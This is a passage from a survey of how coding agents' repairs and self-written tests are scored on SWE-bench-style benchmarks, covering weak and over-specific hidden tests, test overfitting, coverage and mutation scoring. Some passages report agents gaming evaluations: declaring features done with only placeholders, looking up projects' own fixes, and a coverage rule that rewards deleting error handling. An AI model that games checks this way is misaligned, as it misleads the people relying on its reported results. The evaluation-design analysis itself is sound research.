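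Rigorous, lax and misaligned tests can all occur on one issue. SymPy's printer omitted the brackets around certain denominators, which changed the meaning of the formula. One wrong repair avoided the problem by simplifying the input expression and left the faulty type check in place. The rigorous test compared the output with the exact correct text. The lax test only checked that the output differed from the known wrong text, so the wrong repair passed too. The misaligned test required the simplified expression, so the wrong repair passed and the right one failed.

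To classify tests automatically, the researchers had a language model write plausible but wrong variants of the reference patch. They measured how often a generated test accepted a variant that the developers' test rejected. They set the cutoff between rigorous and lax at the median rate, 20.2%, so about half of the fail-to-pass tests count as lax by definition. The labels are useful for comparing tests when studying whether generated tests help a repair, but they don't show that half of all such tests are inadequate.

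Lu and colleagues extend the grid with patches that agents actually wrote. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and used the official tests to sort them into correct and incorrect. Each task has an average of about 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones. To succeed fully, a generated test set must be fail-to-pass on the reference patch, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. GPT-5.6-sol had the best result, meeting the ordinary fail-to-pass rule on 59.29% of tasks and the full rule on 9.21%.

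Part of that fall occurs because a test set must classify every patch in the pool correctly. If it classified each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently, it would classify all 134 correctly on only about 26% of tasks. A score of 9.21% is therefore not comparable with a score from a smaller pool, and it doesn't mean the tests are useless.

On average, GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones, so a developer who used them to screen patches would throw away about half of the good ones. Claude Opus 5's tests accepted 66.76% of the correct patches and had the highest ordinary fail-to-pass rate, 68.17%. But Claude Opus 5 met the full rule on only 7.11% of tasks, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-5.6-sol's result.

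The labels that mark patches as correct or incorrect are themselves open to question. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue mentions neither requirement, so the generated test and the official tests each went beyond it.

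### Hidden tests that accept wrong code

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden tests that were too weak. They had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were at fault.

In one example, the roles in Case A are reversed, and the developers wrote the incomplete test. One issue in the plotting library seaborn was a request for `PolyFit`, which fits a curve to data, to handle missing values in x and y. In the developers' test, the x and y values were missing from the same rows. An agent from IBM dropped the missing values from x and y separately, which works in that test but raises an error when a value is missing only from x, because the two lists then differ in length. The benchmark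 counted the repair as correct.

Yu and colleagues found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads test results from the log could also mistake a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", for the name of the test when a result was spread over two lines. Correcting the program exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed.

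Together, the two corrections removed 169 passing results from SWE-bench Verified and 176 from the smaller Lite version. Amazon's agent, which had led SWE-bench Verified with 55%, fell to 53.6% and tied with an agent called devlo.

*SWE-ABS* used a more aggressive method, in which a language model wrote subtly faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. These new tests produced the 2,184 rejections mentioned earlier, while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

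Scores had to fall or stay level, because extra tests can never make a failing patch pass. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, where they audit the evidence. The important question is whether the newly rejected patches were really wrong. The SWE-ABS researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where a test enforced some detail of the reference patch. They corrected those tests before reporting the main result. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Wu and colleagues point out that 53 in 500 is a share of tasks and does not show how many correct patches the tests rejected.

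Whether a patch is correct can remain debatable even after inspection. One issue in the web framework Django was a request to change how a database password is passed to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not. Those 25 work for ordinary passwords but fail if the password is supplied as a number, a case the developers' tests didn't cover. SWE-ABS counts all 25 as wrong. That is reasonable if the function must accept numbers, but SWE-ABS's summary of the issue doesn't mention them.

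An earlier study, PatchDiff, allowed reviewers to judge a patch uncertain. Wu and colleagues report that automatic comparison with the reference patch flagged 260 of 877 accepted patches as behaving differently. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Counting every difference as an error would hide how often reviewers could not decide.

### Hidden tests that reject correct code

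The opposite error is also common, at least among the tasks that agents fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced one particular implementation. For example, the developers of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, fixed an issue by adding a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the tests import it, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails before any checks run.

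In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. One SymPy pull request fixed three problems in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the task describes only one. Agents often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them, but that is still about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. Vals AI lists a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, which means it failed only 15 tasks. If it was scored on the same tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. To pass such a task, an agent must guess the missing details or have learned them in training. In one run, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from Django's release notes. The tests required this parameter,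 but the issue did not explicitly request it.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which gives agents more detailed requirements. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and called almost 30% of the benchmark broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Longer instructions make scoring less reliable if they contradict the tests. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two.

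### Reference patches that reject a good test

The test stage has the same weakness, because the reference patch is only one correct solution and may not be entirely correct. In the `mean` example, suppose an agent adds a test that `mean` still works on an array from NumPy, Python's standard numerical library:

```python
assert mean(np.array([2, 4])) == 3
```

This test passes on R but fails on R∘X*, because `if not values` raises an error for an array with more than one element. The agent's test has found a regression in the developers' patch. Under the SWT-Bench rule, the whole test set then fails, however good the other tests are. An agent whose patch checked `values is None or len(values) == 0` would have written better code than the developers but still score zero for its tests.

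More often the mismatch is trivial. Filippelli and colleagues have a category for tests that are logically correct but expect output in a different format. In one test for xarray, a library for labelled data, the agent expected the names `axis` and `azimuth_time` in one order, but the code returned them in the other. Whether that test should fail depends on whether anyone relies on the order.

A chained score includes errors from both standards. If hidden tests reject 10% of correct repairs and reference patches reject 10% of sound test sets, a rule that requires passing both will reject 19% of correct submissions, assuming the errors are independent. The errors may well be correlated, since one vague issue can cause both. In the earlier `average` example, the issue did not specify what an empty list should return. An agent that chose `None` for both its patch and its test would produce the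 same results as Case B, where the agent contradicted a clear instruction, so a reviewer would have to read the issue to tell the two apart.

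## Do an agent's own tests improve its repair?

In most experiments, an agent's own tests make little difference to how many tasks it resolves. Good tests can raise the resolve rate and bad ones can lower it, but the agent cannot reliably tell which it has written.

### Asking for more tests, or fewer

The simplest experiment is to change the agent's instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from public runs of mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and reruns four of the models with a different prompt. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had written test files in 2.4% and 62.0% of tasks, and the new prompt told them to write at least one. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner had written them in 97.6% and 88.4% of tasks, and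 the new prompt told them to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −32.9% |

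None of the four changes in resolved tasks is statistically significant. The reduction in token use is much clearer, since Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens per task when it wrote fewer tests.

This doesn't prove that the tests were useless. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss is possible. The models also followed the instruction only some of the time, and they could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it in a test file. The experiment therefore measures the value of creating test files rather than of testing in general. Each model ran only once per task under each prompt, so GPT-5.2's 27 gains and 27 losses may be ordinary variation between runs. Measuring that variation would require a second run with the original prompt.

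Comparing models with each other is even less informative. GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file and resolved 71.8% of tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking nearly always wrote one and resolved 63.4%, but the two models differ in many other ways. Agents also ran their test files more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times on average, versus 4.82 on tasks they resolved), probably because hard tasks take more attempts.

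In the five models that wrote enough tests to analyse, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which may partly explain the small effect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such prints and 5 assertions per resolved task. A print statement leaves the agent to decide whether the value is right. In the earlier `mean` example, the issue asks for 0 on an empty list. An agent that wrongly expects `None` can run `print(mean([]))` on its patch, see `None` and conclude that the patch is correct. Inside a test function, that line would accept any return value, but it would still count as fail-to-pass because it crashes on the base state and runs without error after the reference patch.

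In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues at Google (2026) gave an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro 120 bugs from Google's own software. They ran it 20 times per bug with instructions to write only a fix, and another 20 times with instructions to write a fix and a test in any order. Asking for both led to fixes for eight bugs that the agent never fixed otherwise, but it failed on four that it had fixed when asked only for a fix. In nearly all of these cases only one run in 20 succeeded, so chance could explain the difference. Writing the test didn't noticeably help or harm the repair, but it gave Google's code reviewers something they had asked for, because a test with each fix makes them more confident in the patch.

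### One misreading, two mistakes

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) explains why self-written tests can fail to help. If an agent overlooks part of the issue, as the agent in Case A overlooked `None`, it leaves that part out of both the patch and the test, so the test passes and the agent stops. More tests from the same run may have the same gap.

The researchers, from Microsoft Research and two American universities, describe this as *coupling* between the repair and the evidence for it. In the notation used so far, an ordinary run looks like this:

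(X, E) ∼ π(· | d, R)

Here d is the issue, X is the patch, E is whatever the agent uses, if anything, to check the patch, and π is the model's behaviour, written as a probability distribution. In the formula, X and E come from the same draw, so a single misreading of d can affect the patch, the test and the decision to stop.

Cheng and colleagues' data show that agreement between an agent's test and its fix is useful but limited evidence that the fix is correct. When the two agreed, meaning the test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's fix, the fix passed the developers' hidden test in 45% to 53% of finished runs, depending on the instructions. When the test was also valid against the developers' fix, the figure was 86% to 89%. Even so, among all runs that could write the fix and test in any order, 18% produced a correct fix, compared with 44% of those whose test and fix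 agreed.

Some of that difference arises because easy bugs tend to produce both good tests and good fixes. *FeatureArc* holds the task fixed by comparing runs at the same stage of the same task, in 161 groups where some final self-tests passed and others failed. Within these groups, the self-test result barely predicted whether the code would pass the hidden fail-to-pass tests. The code passed them 52.9% of the time when the agent's own test passed and 47.9% when it failed.

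The order in which an agent writes the test and the fix also matters. Google's agent usually edited the code first when given the choice. When it was told to write the test first, agreement between the test and the fix was a slightly better sign that the fix was correct (53%, against 45% when the test came last). But among runs with a correct fix, 54% had a valid test when the test came last, and only 33% when it came first. A correct fix apparently helps the agent write a correct test, though a mistaken fix can also lead it to write a wrong one.

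*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) also provides evidence against the strongest version of the coupling argument, that models are especially likely to miss their own errors. It studies repairs to code after changes in the libraries the code uses. The study gave every model the same test-writing prompt and ran each model's tests on every model's repairs. If the argument were right, a model's tests should have done worse on its own repairs, but the study found no sign of this. The ability of the test writer seemed to matter more. GPT-5.6-luna wrote valid tests for 71 of 73 tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so for only 30.

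The full comparison covers just 21 tasks and concerns a different kind of coupling. It examines whether two separate runs of one model share a blind spot, whereas Tao and colleagues focus mainly on a single run that writes both the tests and the code. Wu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Hiding a test from the repair agent separates the procedures, but a test from the same model may still rest on the same interpretation of the issue.

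### A separate test agent and a frozen test

ExecCritic, the system that Tao and colleagues built, assigns the two jobs to separate agents. It works as follows:

1. The repair agent works on the task from R and produces a first patch. It receives no test, but it can run its own checks.
2. In a separate run, the test agent reads the issue and R. It never sees the patch. It submits a test, the exact command that runs it, and a short description of the behaviour it checks.
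3. The evaluation harness runs the test on R, where the test must run properly and fail. The test agent has five attempts. If none qualifies, the first patch is final.
4. The harness freezes the test and runs it on the first patch. If the test passes, that patch is final.
5. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the result and some of the output, but not the test's code. It can then revise the patch up to five times. It cannot change the test, but it can submit a patch that still fails if it thinks the test is wrong. After the fifth revision, the latest patch is final.
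6. The benchmark's hidden tests score the final patch.

Nobody checks the test against the reference patch before the repair agent uses it, because a developer with an open issue would have no reference patch. A wrong test can therefore reach the repair agent. For example, the assertion `mean([]) is None` would be accepted because it fails on the base state.

A good test can give the repair agent quite specific feedback. In one Django task, the code had to check the type of the argument `real_apps`. The first patch ran the check only `if real_apps:`, which skips an empty list. The frozen test supplied an empty list and expected an error, and the repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None:`. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the first patch changed the wrong parser. The test's output showed a type description split at a comma, which led the agent to the right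 parser. USEagent often failed to make this kind of switch on the SWETRY tasks. The Sphinx patch passed the hidden tests but still contained the unnecessary first edit.

Tao and colleagues ran this procedure on SWE-bench Verified with the small open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B as the repair agent, before and after extra training. They changed only the source of the tests.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Resolved, original repair agent | Resolved, trained repair agent |
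|---|---|---|---|
| None (first patch) | | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen model | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Hidden fail-to-pass tests | | 69.4% | 77.6% |

A valid test here is a fail-to-pass test. The resolve rates are averages of three repair runs, but the test agent ran only once per issue.

With the original repair agent, the resolve rate ranged from 3.9 points below the no-test figure to 4.1 points above it, depending on the test writer. A test lowers the score only when it rejects a correct patch and the repair agent then breaks that patch while trying to pass the test. If a test accepts the first patch, the run ends and the score stays the same, however weak the test is. In this procedure, a test that requires the wrong behaviour is therefore worse than one that checks too little.

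In the last row of the table, the repair agent gets feedback from the developers' hidden tests, which no real user would have. Even then, the original agent left 30.6% of tasks unresolved. Better tests would help, but much of the remaining difficulty is in the repair.

GPT-5.6 resolved more tasks when it was given tests that the same model had written separately. On SWE-bench Verified, its resolve rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7%, about half the gain from hidden-test feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, the rate rose only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although hidden-test feedback raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of a Pro task. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified. This explanation is a guess, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

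### How training made the tests better

Training on 5,000 example runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the test agent's share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward for each result, then raised it to 62.2%.

A test that wasn't fail-to-pass earned nothing. The reward for a valid test depended on how well it sorted up to eight patches that Tao and colleagues had already labelled as correct or incorrect:

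balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct patches accepted + share of incorrect patches rejected)

A test that accepted every patch or rejected every patch would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on a pool of correct and incorrect patches. The test agent got the full reward of 1.0 only for sorting every patch correctly, and 0.2 if balanced accuracy was below 0.8. A high reward therefore required more than reproducing the bug.

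The skill carried over unevenly to other languages. After training on Python alone, the agent wrote valid tests for 66.7% of the Rust tasks but only 2.4% of the Java tasks.

The trained pair resolved 72.6% of tasks, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent's first patches. Tao and colleagues point out that the comparison is not compute-matched. The higher figure includes the work of the test agent and the additional revisions. An agent given the same extra compute but no test might also have found some of its mistakes. The revisions were fairly short, averaging 13 turns in the 120 runs that needed them, but writing the tests took additional compute.

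Extra revisions alone cannot explain all the results, because tests from the original Qwen model also led to revisions and the score fell. But the experiment never had the same run write both the patch and a frozen test. It therefore shows that good tests from outside can help a repair agent, but not how much of the benefit comes from separating writing tests from repairing code.

### Repairs that fit the test and miss the issue

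A separately written test can still lead to a wrong repair. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The patches came from Agentless, which repairs code in fixed steps, and the tests came from e-Otter++, a dedicated test generator. Both tools ran on the same model for the 449 issues in TDD-Bench Verified.

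With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches (33.0%) failed. Wu and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as shares of all tasks. Out of all 449 issues, the shares are 11.1% and 12.9%.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to improve the 220 Claude patches that had failed their generated tests. For up to 15 rounds, a model revised either the code or the test based on the results. Only 22 patches ended up passing their generated tests, and 14 of these failed the hidden tests. Of the other eight, one had been correct before the loop started, so the loop fixed seven. It also broke two patches that had been correct, leaving a net gain of five tasks.

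In one case, the Django admin site showed the JSON value `{"foo": "bar"}` with Python's single quotes on read-only pages. The generated test checked only that value. The revised patch passed this test by converting values to JSON, but if conversion failed it showed the placeholder for an empty field, which would have hidden a user's data. The hidden tests included a value that cannot be converted and required the page to show it in Python's notation.

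Withholding the test's code from Claude did not solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether the test had passed, 14 patches eventually passed it, but eight of those failed the hidden tests. Even when Claude had the developers' tests, 13 of the 223 patches that passed them broke existing behaviour.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 74 when it wrote its own test to reproduce the bug, and 71, 71 and 73 when each of three specialised test generators replaced that step. The differences are too small to rank the generators, but specialised tests clearly brought no large improvement.

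In one of the lost tasks, the Django admin showed Chinese characters in JSON fields as escape codes, in editable forms and on read-only pages. The generated test was valid but checked only the forms. The agent repaired the forms, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the read-only pages unchanged.

Guo and colleagues responded by using tests to find the cause of a bug. Their system, SWE-Doctor, divides an issue into separate requirements, writes a test for each, and runs the tests in a debugger. The repair agent receives a diagnosis that includes the suspected location and the values seen while the code ran. It must check the patch against each requirement before submitting it. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor resolved 75.7% of the bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On Python bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, compared with 50.5%.

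This approach can make use of an invalid test, because a test with the wrong expected answer may still execute the faulty code, and the record of that execution can help locate the fault. In a trial on 50 Pro issues, removing the debugging stage reduced the resolve rate from 56% to 48%, a difference of only four issues. The loss came entirely from issues with invalid tests. SWE-Doctor cost $0.43 per issue on SWE-bench Verified, compared with $0.23 for mini-SWE-agent.

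### Why some studies find a clear benefit

Two other studies are more encouraging. In *ReProAgent* (2026), feedback from generated tests increased the number of successful repairs from 194 to 226 on SWE-bench Verified and from 99 to 120 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. *REAgent* (2026) reports that generated tests helped repair even though many of them were wrong. The average share of correct tests ranged from 23% to 46% and rose with more iterations. The low end of that range is close to the 22.2% at which tests lowered the score in ExecCritic.

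The number of correct repairs each agent starts with may explain part of the difference. Feedback raises the resolve rate when it fixes more patches than it breaks, and an agent that starts with 194 correct repairs has fewer to break than one that starts with about 306 (61.2% of 500 tasks). The systems also use tests differently. Using a doubtful test to choose among several finished patches carries a different risk from letting an agent keep editing until the test passes. None of these studies varies the starting point and the use of tests separately, so they don't show which matters more.

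Strong models still write tests that reject correct code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four such models write whole test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request.

| Model | Suites that accept the correct code | Suites that reject wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
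| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |

The second column is very uncertain because it is based on only 7 to 20 repositories per model. Still, none of the models did well on both measures. The 30.1% for GPT-5.6 is far below the 87.8% for GPT-5.6-sol in ExecCritic, but the tasks differ, and a whole test suite is more likely than one focused test to check for something the specification never required.

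### What an evaluation should report

A benchmark for chained tasks should report the share of valid tests alongside the resolve rate. In ExecCritic, the same repair agent scored 57.3% or 65.3% depending on who wrote the tests. A reader who saw only the resolve rates might mistake this for a difference in repair skill. Where labelled patches are available, the benchmark should also report how many correct patches the tests accept and how many incorrect ones they reject, since wrongly rejecting a patch has different effects from wrongly accepting one.

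A study of this question also needs a no-test condition that clearly states what the agent may do. Chen and colleagues used "no test" to mean no new test files, while Tao and colleagues used it to mean no supplied test and still let the agent check its own work. Guo and colleagues' baseline wrote its own reproduction test, so it was not a no-test condition. A stricter version would forbid the agent from running any code it wrote as a check, though that would be an unnatural way to work.

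The conditions should have equal budgets, because a gain from tests could otherwise come from more computation. They should also have several runs per task, since a result like GPT-5.2's, in which 27 tasks changed in each direction, is otherwise impossible to interpret.

Researchers could directly measure the coupling between an agent's tests and its repair by giving one repair agent tests from three sources: its own run, a separate run of the same model, and a different model that writes valid tests at a similar rate. Comparing repair results for the first two sources would show the effect of writing the tests and the repair in the same run. If results differed between the last two, that would suggest that separate runs of one model share blind spots. None of the experiments described here includes all three sources.

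The harness should also save tests during the run, because the final patch may not contain them. In Google's experiment, the most common failure was a patch with no test. Usually the agent had written a test but deleted it before finishing. In 77% of these cases, it had treated the test as a temporary check on the fix.

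## How should a new feature and its tests be scored together?

Suppose a user asks for a function that turns text such as `1h30m` into a number of seconds. It should raise a `ValueError` if the text is empty or ends in a number without a unit. The developers add `parse_duration(text)`. An agent given the same request must write both the function and its tests.

A new function such as `parse_duration` has no earlier faulty behaviour for a test to reproduce. Every test that calls it fails on the base state R, even an incorrect one such as `assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 7`, so only a run on a correct version of the feature can separate a good test from a bad one.

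Even that run may give the wrong result, because the request doesn't specify the function's name. An agent could reasonably choose `to_seconds` and write correct code and tests. The hidden tests would still fail on the agent's code because they import `parse_duration`, and the agent's tests would fail on the reference patch because they import `to_seconds`.

Agents implement the same feature in different ways. *RACE-Bench* (2026) gives them the developers' fail-to-pass tests along with the request, so they can see which names the tests use. Even so, only 74.8% of the successful patches covered every specific task in the benchmark's breakdown of the developers' solution. The rest most often used a smaller or different implementation.

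Agents also get names wrong when the code already exists. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) examined attempts by the agent Codex that produced no passing test. With each of two models, over 40% of these attempts used a missing or misunderstood interface. In 40 tests for the online shop software PrestaShop, the agent called `Tools::link_rewrite()`, which the project does not have.

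### Coverage can reward missing code

REPOFEAT's listed rule, coverage of the newly produced code, avoids the naming problem because the agent's tests only have to run on the agent's own code. But the agent then also controls how many lines there are to cover. Take this version of the function:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    units = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    total = 0
    number = ""
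    for char in text:
        if char.isdigit():
            number += char
        else:
            total += int(number) * units[char]
            number = ""
    return total
```

`parse_duration` has 10 executable lines, not counting `else:`. The single test `assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400` executes all of them, giving full line coverage. Yet the function returns 0 for an empty string and for `"90"`, where the user wanted errors.

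A complete version needs four more lines: `if not text:` and a `raise ValueError` line before the loop, and `if number:` and another `raise ValueError` line after it. The same test executes both conditions but neither `raise`, so coverage falls to 12 out of 14, or 86%. Under a rule requiring full coverage, the incomplete function would pass and the complete one would fail, so an agent could improve its score by deleting its error handling.

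SWT-Bench's change coverage does not have this flaw, because it counts lines in the reference patch and these are the same for every agent. But it still doesn't check results. The following test executes all 14 lines of the complete function and would pass on almost any version of it:

```python
for text in ["1h30m", "", "90"]:
    try:
        parse_duration(text)
    except ValueError:
        pass
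```

Passing every test can be just as misleading on a large program. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program that passed all of its agent-written tests but at first could build little more than a simple C program. Agents had declared some features complete after writing only placeholders. Finding and fixing the gaps took about another week.

### FeatureBench scores the code

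*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to score new features. Its 200 tasks come from 24 Python projects. To settle the naming problem, each task description gives the import path, function signatures and expected behaviour.

A feature's history is often spread over several pull requests, so Zhou and colleagues work backwards from the project's tests:

1. They run the feature's tests and a sample of other tests, and record which functions call which.
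2. They remove the functions that only the feature's tests reach, and keep those that the other tests also use.
3. They check that the stripped project fails the feature's tests but passes the others, and that restoring the removed code makes everything pass.
4. They generate the task description from the removed code, its documentation and the tests.

The removed code serves as the reference patch. At level 1, the agent adds the feature to the stripped project, and the reference patch averages 790 lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench. At level 2, the agent builds the same functionality from scratch without seeing the project. At both levels, the agent receives the whole request at once, whereas *FeatureArc* spreads a feature over several requests.

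FeatureBench reports both the resolved rate and a *passed rate*, the average share of fail-to-pass tests that pass. Lewis used the same partial-credit measure. Zhou and colleagues tested models from late 2025.

| Agent | Resolved | Passed | Resolved, level 1 | Resolved, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 12.5% | 41.7% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 43.3% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
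| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0% | 32.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

The top three agents rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Zhou and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that level 2 is harder. The percentages are consistent with 166 tasks at level 1 and only 34 at level 2, so 5.9% at level 2 would be two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro also did slightly better at level 2 than at level 1.

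Implementing features in large software systems remains hard for newer models. In *LoLBench* (2026), the best of 28 agents, running Claude Opus 5, resolved 14% of tasks, and the average was 3.4%.

In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent much like the specification-first one Applis and colleagues had suggested. It writes executable checks of the feature's structure and behaviour, then edits the code until the checks pass. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it resolved 28 of FeatureBench's 200 tasks, while four other agents using the same model resolved between 18 and 26. FeatureBench does not score the checks themselves.

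Zhou and colleagues also tested agents without showing them the interface, on a random sample of 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex's score fell from 20.0% to 16.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 10.0% to 3.3%. They take this as evidence that a clear interface helps agents reason. But the drops total three tasks, and a correct function would also have failed the hidden tests if the agent gave it a different name.

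Showing the agents the hidden tests had a much larger effect, raising the two resolved rates to 63.3% and 60.0%. Good tests clearly help an agent build a feature, but this gain probably overstates the benefit of separately written tests, because the hidden tests also decided the score and an agent could fit its code to them.

### SWE Atlas scores the tests

The test-writing part of SWE Atlas covers the other half of the job. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, give the agent a project whose code already works and describe in ordinary language what it should test. There are 90 such tasks, and a submission has to pass three checks:

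- **Manifest.** The agent lists every test it added, and a language model judges whether the list matches the submitted patch. The harness uses the list to find the tests it must run.
- **Mutation.** The listed tests must pass on the working code. The harness then replaces the body of the relevant functions with a stub, such as `return true`, and the tests must fail.
- **Rubric.** A language model marks the tests against yes-or-no criteria that software engineers wrote for the task. Only the criteria on whether the tests cover the required cases affect the score.

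The broken version of the code is a *mutant*, and a test that fails on it *kills* the mutant. In one task from the document manager paperless-ngx, the stub made the function `handle_mail_rule` do nothing and return 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages already marked as read. Its test expected a result of 0, no further calls and two messages in the mailbox, all of which are also true when the function does nothing. The engineers' tests instead marked messages as read, deleted them or moved them, so they failed on the stub.

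The best score in the original experiments was 44.4%, for GPT-5.4 in Codex. The current table in Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* lists Fable 5.1 at 67.0%, Claude Opus 5 at 62.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 50.7%. The margins of error are between five and six points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Older scores may not be directly comparable, because Scale Labs changed the dataset in July 2026 after finding that some models were looking up the projects' own fixes.

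Running the tests is better than comparing their text with that of the engineers' tests. Raghavendra and colleagues checked four sets of runs and found that the successful submissions shared only about a tenth of their added lines with the reference tests. They acknowledge, however, that the stub is a crude fault. If the stub for `parse_duration` returned 0, the test on `1h30m` would fail as required, even though it checks neither error. The test `assert parse_duration("0m") == 0` is sensible but would pass on the stub. Scale Labs requires every listed test to fail on the stub, so including this one would make the whole submission fail.

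The rubric can catch the missing error cases, but it may also favour the reference solution. In one example from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a rubric caught a fault that the hidden tests had missed, and the patch scored 0.083 against the reference's 0.958. Most of the gap came from other criteria, some of which required the same mechanism as the reference. For SWE Atlas, three experts reviewed each task, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two of them marked as invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

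### Using many small faults

A finer mutation check uses many mutants, each with one small fault:

mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

Four mutants of `parse_duration` could be a stub that returns 0, a version that counts a minute as 6 seconds, one that doesn't check for empty text, and one that doesn't check for a missing unit. The test on `1h30m` kills the first two, so it scores 2/4. Adding a test for empty text and another for a missing unit raises the score to 4/4. The loop without assertions executes every line but kills none of the mutants.

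*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) applies this method to 165 command-line programs, with an average of 74 mutants per program. Each mutant violates one requirement in a detailed written specification. Agents wrote a test suite from the specification and, as a separate task, wrote the program itself.

| Model | Reference tests that its program passes | Its tests that accept the reference program | Mutants that its tests kill |
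|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 94.4% | 37.7% |

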